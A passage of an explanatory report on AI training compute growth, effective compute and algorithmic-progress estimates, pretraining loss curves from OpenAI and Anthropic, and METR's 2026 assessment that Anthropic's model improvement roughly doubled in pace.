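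The result depends heavily on one company. Without xAI's models, the largest entry is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the record after Gemini Ultra grew only about 3.2-fold per year. Other well-known models of 2025 used far less compute. DeepSeek's R1, for example, used about 1/125 as much as Grok 4.

OpenAI's models show how a company can depart from the trend. Compute grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then tenfold in just under two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, or about 3.2-fold a year. GPT-5 then became OpenAI's main model even though it probably took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which suggests that the company saw more to gain from other improvements than from a larger pretraining run. GPT-5 is not on Epoch AI's list, so it does not directly affect the measured trend for notable models.

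As of September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest publicly known training run. If the compute of the largest run had grown fourfold each year since GPT-3, it would reach about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in December 2026, five times Grok 4's compute. Even the outside guess of 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos Preview is well below that. The public evidence does not show whether growth in the largest runs has slowed since mid-2025 or a developer has trained a much larger model whose compute outsiders cannot estimate.

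In November 2026, Epoch AI still put growth at fivefold a year. However, a line fitted to several years of data responds slowly to a change in the latest year, especially when many of the newest models have no estimate. A shared bias in the estimates would also distort the fitted rate, and Epoch AI's regression for notable models assumes that there is none. If estimated compute rises fivefold a year for six years but the final estimate is three times too high, true growth between the two endpoints is only 4.2-fold a year. Such an error is realistic, because Anthropic has said that outsiders typically overestimated its models' training compute.

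Spending figures are less uncertain, although they cover all of a company's computing. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. If each dollar also bought 1.49 times as much computation as the year before, Anthropic's total compute grew about sixfold a year and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold. Both companies could therefore have kept increasing the size of their training runs at the old pace, but whether they did depends on how they divided their compute.

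### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, about two-thirds to other research and development, and about a quarter to serving users.

More recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned initial public offering. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the filing to estimate the following division of the company's compute.

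| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving paying customers slightly more than doubled. A chip shortage may be part of the reason, as Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had available.

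The filing does not separate spending on final runs from spending on experiments, but a rough calculation suggests that a final run can be a small share of the total. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. That is just over 2% of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and most of its models that year took less compute than such a run. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion, or nearly a quarter of that spending. These percentages are approximate because Anthropic uses several kinds of chips and probably pays different prices.

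Experiments take so much compute because researchers need them to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labor and compute makes it twice as fast. So a developer whose researchers become more productive, for example because AI systems write their code, also has a reason to buy more compute for experiments. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli's main argument does not depend on their exact values.

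Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures on the company's use of research compute. As Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, which lowers both figures.

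Final training runs take a small share of a developer's total compute, so they can grow faster or slower than the total for several years. In 2024, OpenAI could have doubled the compute for its final runs without buying more chips by raising their share from 7% to 14%, which would have left less for experiments or users. A company can also buy several times as many chips and use nearly all of them for experiments, so that its spending rises quickly but its final runs hardly grow.

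## Effective compute: counting better algorithms as extra compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency developers have gained from better methods and data since a reference date. If a developer trains a model with C FLOP, and the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of A since that date, the model's effective compute is C × A. The developer would have needed this much compute to reach the same performance with the older methods and data.

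Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP at the reference date. Over the next two years, the compute used in its largest training run grows fivefold a year. Algorithmic progress also cuts the compute required for a given performance by a factor of six each year, about the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

| | Reference date | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
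| Training compute, C (FLOP) | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Efficiency factor, A | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| Effective compute, C × A (FLOP) | 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 |

The last model uses 25 times as much compute as the original, but it should perform as well as a model trained with the old algorithms on 900 times the original's compute. This result depends heavily on the growth of A, which researchers know much less precisely than the growth of C. Effective compute would rise 225-fold in two years if A grew threefold a year, and 2,500-fold if A grew tenfold a year.

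Effective compute is a hypothetical quantity, because nobody trains a model with outdated methods and 9 × 10^27 FLOP to check the calculation. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, we can't tell from data on existing models what would have happened if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with ten times the compute and the techniques of its time. The concept also fits distilled models poorly. Distillation lets a developer use a large model to train a small one with very little compute, but it can't give a developer whose largest run is 10^25 FLOP capabilities beyond those of its largest model.

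### The gain from a single improvement

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the compute needed to reach a given level of performance without it, divided by the compute needed with it. For example, the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a loss of 1.99 for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which took about 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP to train. According to the formula, a 35-billion-parameter model trained on 700 billion tokens would reach the same loss with only 1.47 × 10^23 FLOP. The better balance between model size and training data therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.4.

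The gain can vary with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore define it as a function f(C), so that the new method with C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as the old method with C FLOP. For a developer who switches from the 2020 advice on balancing model size and data to the 2022 advice, their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24.

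A is the combined effect of all improvements since the reference date, but multiplying their separate gains can overstate it. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements in a small model, the total gain was 7.9×, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7×. Some improvements evidently overlap, so a developer who already uses one gains less from adding another.

Improvements made after pretraining also count as extra compute. They don't lower the pretraining loss, so researchers measure them with test scores. If a model given a new kind of further training scores as well as a model trained without it on ten times the compute, the gain is 10. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that individual post-training techniques usually give gains of 5 to 30, according to Epoch AI's survey of published estimates. In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning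 models gave a gain of about 10 on science and mathematics tests. These figures leave out the extra test-time compute that reasoning models use.

There is no reliable estimate of how fast gains from post-training accumulate. Anthropic's safety policy gives an informal estimate of threefold a year, but no reasoning for it. To produce a reliable one, researchers would need to know how much compute developers use for post-training, which developers rarely publish.

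### Early estimates

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown estimated A for image recognition. They took AlexNet's performance as a fixed target, found models that reached it with less and less compute, and measured how fast the requirement fell. It fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The method becomes unreliable when few models qualify. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. This gap mostly reflects a difference between two companies, since OpenAI did not develop its methods in the month after Grok 4's release. Treating it as one month of progress would imply that compute requirements fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

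In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to several hundred language models. Gundlach and colleagues report that Ho's team found efficiency doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year, and rose about 22,000-fold in total from 2012 to 2023. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives an interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year for this estimate.

The statistical model assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, but some developers are ahead of others. If those with better methods also train larger models, it is hard to tell from the data whether methods or compute produced the better results. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

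### From benchmark scores to a yearly rate

The December 2025 study *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has the advantage of a longer record of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues applied the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. On the study's own scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, the researchers assumed that

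capability = k × ln(C) + b

C is the model's training compute, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant k determines how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. With k = 0.18, for example, ten times the compute adds 0.18 × ln 10, or about 0.41 units of capability. Better methods raise b, so a model is more capable with the same compute.

Suppose two models have the same capability, but the newer one has a higher b. Then k × ln(C_old) + b_old = k × ln(C_new) + b_new, and rearranging gives

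C_old / C_new = exp((b_new − b_old) / k)

If the models are a year apart, this ratio is the yearly growth of A.

To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in methods. They used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta trained four sizes in each generation with the same recipe. They then subtracted k × ln(C) from each leading model's capability to find its b, and measured how fast b rose over time.

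For the first LLaMA generation, k is 0.18 and b rose by 0.30 a year, so the efficiency gain is exp(0.30 / 0.18) = exp(1.67) = 5.3, or about fivefold a year. The table shows the same calculation for all three generations.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Recomputed gain | Published gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5.3× | 5× (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 3.7× | 4× (1–10) |
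| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 28× | 20× (7–50) |

The recomputed gain for LLaMA 3.1 differs from the published one because k and the rise in b are rounded, and small changes in either change the exponential a lot. With the average k of 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 a year, the gain is exp(1.77), or about sixfold a year. This is the study's headline estimate, with a range of 1- to 50-fold across the three generations.

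A lower k means that compute contributed less to capability, which raises the estimate in two ways. More of the observed improvement must have come from better methods, and matching a given improvement with compute alone would take more compute. The researchers are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the estimates are about fourfold and fivefold.

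Other reasonable choices also change the result considerably:

| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the LLaMA generations, most capable models | 6× | 1–50 |
| k from the LLaMA generations, models with the highest b | 9× | 3–40 |
| k from all models with compute estimates, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5 |
| Regression of capability on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40 |
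| Direct comparison of similarly capable models | 10× | 2–400 |

The estimate of 2.7-fold is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so when researchers fit one line through all models, k includes some of the benefit of the better methods. The regression on compute and date has a related problem, since the two rose together and the data contain little information about their separate effects. Including distilled models in the main analysis makes less difference, and gives about fivefold a year.

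The results also depend on outsiders' estimates of training compute. If analysts think a model took four times as much compute as it did, they will underestimate its A by the same factor. The two errors cancel, so the estimate of effective compute stays the same, but its division between C and A is wrong. If analysts overestimated Anthropic's compute by a larger factor for its newer models, Anthropic's methods have improved faster than a calculation based on those estimates suggests.

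In Epoch AI's newsletter, a researcher who contributed to several of the published estimates gives a best guess of tenfold progress a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, counting all stages of training. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU's exam questions. A simple comparison of the two implies progress of two- to fivefold a year. Developers may have improved performance more on the tasks in benchmarks than on others, in which case all such estimates are somewhat too high.

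### How much of the gain comes from data

The term "algorithmic progress" is somewhat misleading because much of A may come from better data. DeepSeek released V3 nearly six years after OpenAI released GPT-2. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are quite similar. Epoch AI thinks data probably explains most of the difference. Developers trained early models on nearly raw web pages, but now they filter the text, choose the mixture carefully and add synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. They also spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning.

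Some of the apparent gain from data is uncounted compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. The Rosetta Stone study tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress, so distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Filtered text may also contribute less to efficiency than commonly believed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison by researchers who reported a tenfold efficiency gain for their own dataset, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. The comparison used runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, so it does not show how much data quality helps in the largest runs.

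### Cheaper old capabilities and better leading models

One measure of algorithmic progress is how fast the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls, which matters for the spread of capabilities to other developers. Another is how much more capable the best developers can make a model with the same compute, which matters for forecasts of the leading models.

If k stays constant, the two measures are equivalent. When A rises by a factor of six, reaching a given capability takes a sixth as much compute, and a model trained with unchanged compute gains 0.168 × ln(6), or 0.30 units of capability. This is more than half of the 0.55 units that the most capable models gained each year in the Rosetta Stone data. The researchers give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units for the gain at fixed compute.

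They also measured both quantities directly. Among models of similar capability, the training compute required fell 2- to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10. Among models trained with similar compute, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. At k = 0.168, a gain of 0.4 units corresponds to an elevenfold reduction in compute, so the medians agree well. But the ranges are wide because the groups often contained fewer than ten models, so this agreement is only weak evidence that k is constant.

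In practice the rates can differ a lot. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it contributes little to a model meant to surpass every possible teacher. Other improvements raise k as well as b, so developers with the most compute benefit most. Suppose a new method increases k from 0.16 to 0.18 and performs the same as the old one at 10^20 FLOP. Matching a 10^22 FLOP run of the new method would take 1.8 times as much compute with the old one, but matching a 10^26 FLOP run would take 5.6 times as much, so no single value of A would describe the improvement.

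Rosetta Stone acknowledges that progress could work this way. It assumes that A is the same at every scale because it had too few leading models at very different levels of compute to test whether A varies.

### The evidence that gains depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, a leading design before the Transformer appeared in 2017. They trained each in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. They also trained a Transformer with four components changed back to early designs.

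For each design, they subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 from the loss and measured how fast the rest fell as compute (C) grew. It fell as C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and C^−0.089 for the older one, but only as C^−0.067 for the LSTM. The improvements made to Transformers since 2017 therefore saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale in the experiments, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale.

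To match a Transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM by about 2.4. The gain was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of notable 2017 models gives a gain of 77.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. The table's gain from the LSTM to the Transformer assumes developers followed the 2020 advice on model size. The next row adds the gain from the 2022 advice.

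| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, an earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 91% for 2025 levels of compute. At 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together might give only about a 20-fold gain.

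If most gains depend on scale, A is a function of C. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, uses figures from the earlier version to compare A's historical growth with its growth at constant compute. As compute rose, A grew 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have grown 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer.

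The growth rate of A also depends on the reference method, and an old one can make it look as if developers keep finding new improvements when they are only adding compute. For example, developers could stop inventing methods and just train modern Transformers with a mixture of experts, using more compute each year. Their efficiency would still appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. It wouldn't improve at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that the mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain.

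This also matters for proposals to limit training compute. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement to cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. If A grew threefold a year regardless of scale, models trained at the cap would have 243 times the effective compute after five years. A cap would hold back capabilities for longer if many of the gains appear only in larger runs.

### How strong this evidence is

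The study's main weakness is that its conclusion for 2023 extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than 10^17 FLOP. A small error in the exponents therefore has a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

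The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that similarly extensive tuning might improve how LSTMs scale. The experiments also did not test improvements from data, tokenizers, mixtures of experts or post-training. These could explain part of the gap between the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain and the 2024 study's 22,000-fold gain, which is about 6.5 times as large.

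Outside researchers often have limited budgets. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes another set of experiments meant to separate compute-dependent from compute-independent improvements. The team had the budget to test changes to attention, the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to each other, but not a full mixture of experts.

Work on mixtures of experts suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated how much efficiency gains depend on scale. Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Both find that the gain grows with compute. The estimates differ too much to give a reliable size for the effect, but neither study fits a constant factor of two.

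The benefit of reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. A model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward its successes, and small models stop improving at a lower level than large ones. But nobody has measured the compute-equivalent gain of reinforcement learning across a wide range of scales. Some other improvements lose value as compute grows. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped when compute was scarce but became harmful with enough compute.

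Scale dependence does not easily explain all recent progress. Epoch AI points out that capabilities have lately improved even though training compute has not grown much. Better data would explain this more naturally than a few old inventions whose benefits increase with scale. The experiments are good evidence that algorithmic efficiency has depended on training compute in the past, especially because of the Transformer, but they provide little evidence about improvements developers have made since 2023.

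### Measuring progress more often

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) asks whether AI systems that do AI research could improve rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends partly on how fast A would grow at constant compute, which the historical growth rate overstates if larger training runs contributed to past growth. Davidson accepts that many improvements depend on scale but expects this to distort developers' own measurements very little.

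The size of the overestimate depends on how much compute grew between when developers discovered an improvement and when they measured its benefit. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The company calculates from the scaling curve of its 2025 methods that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The gain appears to be 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

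To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company would train a model with its 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5. The company's original figure was only slightly too high, because compute had only tripled and the comparison used year-old methods. The corrected rate of progress is about a quarter lower on a logarithmic scale.

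The LSTM experiments support the point about short intervals. With the exponents Gundlach and colleagues measured, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 15, but a threefold increase multiplies it by only about 1.5. Most improvements since 2017 seem to depend much less on scale than the Transformer does, so the distortion from a year of growth should usually be smaller. Using last year's methods as the reference also stops older inventions from inflating the result, since both models already use them.

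Davidson's argument is therefore compatible with the results of Gundlach and colleagues. Most of the gain since 2012 could depend on scale even if a company's yearly measurements are nearly correct. But the argument applies only to measurements made this way, and Davidson is guessing that AI companies measure this way. It does not apply to the 22,000-fold estimate, which covers more than a decade in which compute grew enormously.

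It also leaves open whether developers would keep finding improvements at the same rate if compute stopped growing. Forethought points out that a scale-dependent improvement is easier to notice in a large experiment, where its advantage is larger. Some ideas may look useless until developers can test them with more compute, so progress at constant compute could slow even if each year's measured gain had been accurate. Forethought adds that the opposite is also possible, because the largest runs may have made it possible to discover many improvements that researchers have not yet found.

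### The data that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from training models with last year's and this year's methods at several levels of compute, up to the largest affordable. If the new methods save the same proportion of compute at each level, A and C are separate over that range. If the proportion saved grows with compute, the results would show how much of the measured progress came from larger runs. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which is far beyond most academic budgets but small compared with what leading developers spend on research.

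Developers probably have some of this evidence already, because they train smaller models to forecast the performance of larger ones. They have recently begun to publish related data. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* plotted the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 against time, and in December Kaplan did the same for Anthropic's models. To separate A from C, researchers would also need the compute of each model and the results of older methods at the same scales. They would need test scores too, because pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

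Companies have a commercial reason to withhold such figures. METR's staff saw internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. Even with access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

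## What drove the capability gains of 2024 to 2026

Larger training runs explain only part of AI models' progress from 2024 to 2026. OpenAI's models improved greatly in 2024 and 2025, mainly because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, while their pretraining loss hardly changed. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, by more than extra compute alone could plausibly explain. METR found that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, although training compute was not growing any faster.

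### The acceleration since 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than it did before, according to Epoch AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 154. The growth of METR's time horizons also sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

Both changes came at about the time developers introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI separately analyzed four measures and found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best overall fit for three. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Other curves fit the individual measures about as well, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain. The fourth measure, based on a test of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

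Within a few months, developers expanded reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and let them use more test-time compute. Pretraining may have improved as well. The timing of the gains therefore doesn't show which change was responsible. Pretraining loss helps separate these causes because it reflects only the first stage of training.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss is measured on OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Recent models are below 0.8, and one with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40%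 for GPT-4 and 47% for the model that began to solve open problems.

The improvement was very uneven. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss of 0.876. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's next, unreleased model continues the decline.

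Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 gives a rough idea of how much compute alone lowers loss. GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute, but its loss was only about 0.03 lower. If every further tenfold increase lowered the loss by the same amount, getting from 0.876 to 0.76 would take more than 2,000 times GPT-4.5's compute, or over 4 × 10^29 FLOP. That is some 800 times the compute of the largest publicly known training run. OpenAI must therefore have improved its methods or data considerably.

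One weakness of this calculation is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to put more text into each token. A longer token is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model predicts the text equally well. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. But even if the change hid half of GPT-4.5's improvement, reaching 0.76 would still take about 50 times its compute, or 10^28 FLOP.

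Pachocki attributes most of the steep fall in 2026 to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the research. He doesn't say how much came from compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

The curve also fits press reports from 2024. OpenAI was then training Orion, which it later released as GPT-4.5. Understanding AI cited reports that Orion improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Large runs had reportedly disappointed Google and Anthropic too. So developers were getting less than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs just as their best models began to improve faster.

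### Models with equal loss and unequal capability

Kaplan replied to Pachocki in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He also compared loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's published scores. The following figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

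| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. Better pretraining therefore made a model more capable, but OpenAI gained about twice as much by training a model of GPT-4o's quality to reason. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly the same loss.

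Reinforcement learning helps because predicting text is different from completing a task. A pretrained model learns to imitate all kinds of writing, good and bad, and most writing leaves out the work that went into it. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for completing tasks, so it learns to work in steps, check intermediate results and start again when an approach fails. This training does not change how well the original pretrained model predicts text.

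The comparison can't separate the effect of this training from the effect of test-time compute. o1 and o3 write long chains of reasoning for each answer and would score lower without them. But giving GPT-4o more test-time compute would not have had the same effect, because a model has to learn to use long reasoning.

Developers initially used very little compute for reinforcement learning. For o1, it was probably less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Developers could multiply that amount several times without making the whole training run much larger. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, argues that this kind of growth is temporary. It estimates that time horizons recently grew about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of compute. There was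 no sign of such a slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026.

### What loss is good for

Loss figures from different companies are not comparable. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, and code is more predictable than most prose. A model whose training data resembles the test text will have a lower loss than an equally capable model whose data doesn't. Companies also use different tokenizers. They could correct for that by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

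Kaplan and Pachocki still value loss. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki argues that it stays informative when other tests don't. Most modern tests would have been far too hard for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and GPT-4 had nearly mastered the tests from those earlier models' time, but researchers can measure how well all three models predict text.

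Pachocki acknowledges that loss is a poor guide to performance on particular tasks and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which affects how impressive a given improvement is. Between GPT-4 and the model with a loss of 0.76, OpenAI removed 37% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.5, or 58% if it is 0.65.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on recent progress comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, figures on training compute and staff numbers,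 and internal surveys. It withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks where success is easy to check. Almost all of METR's baseline period comes after the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, so the doubling is in addition to that acceleration.

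The main published evidence is METR's estimate that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

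METR also said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still account for much of the progress in both periods if it grew at the same rate in each, but it would not explain why the second period was faster. The finding is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that Anthropic began to enlarge its training runs more quickly. It also fits Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

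METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR saw only early signs of AI making important contributions on its own. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

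The true acceleration is probably less than twofold. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Progress during the baseline period may also have been unusually slow. Tests made of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary work, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show this. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's time horizons would predict.

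Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

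METR's access showed that Anthropic's public statements about how much AI was speeding up its research had been somewhat low. In August the company had said that the speedup was not yet a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher value as plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

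### Research compute as a rival explanation

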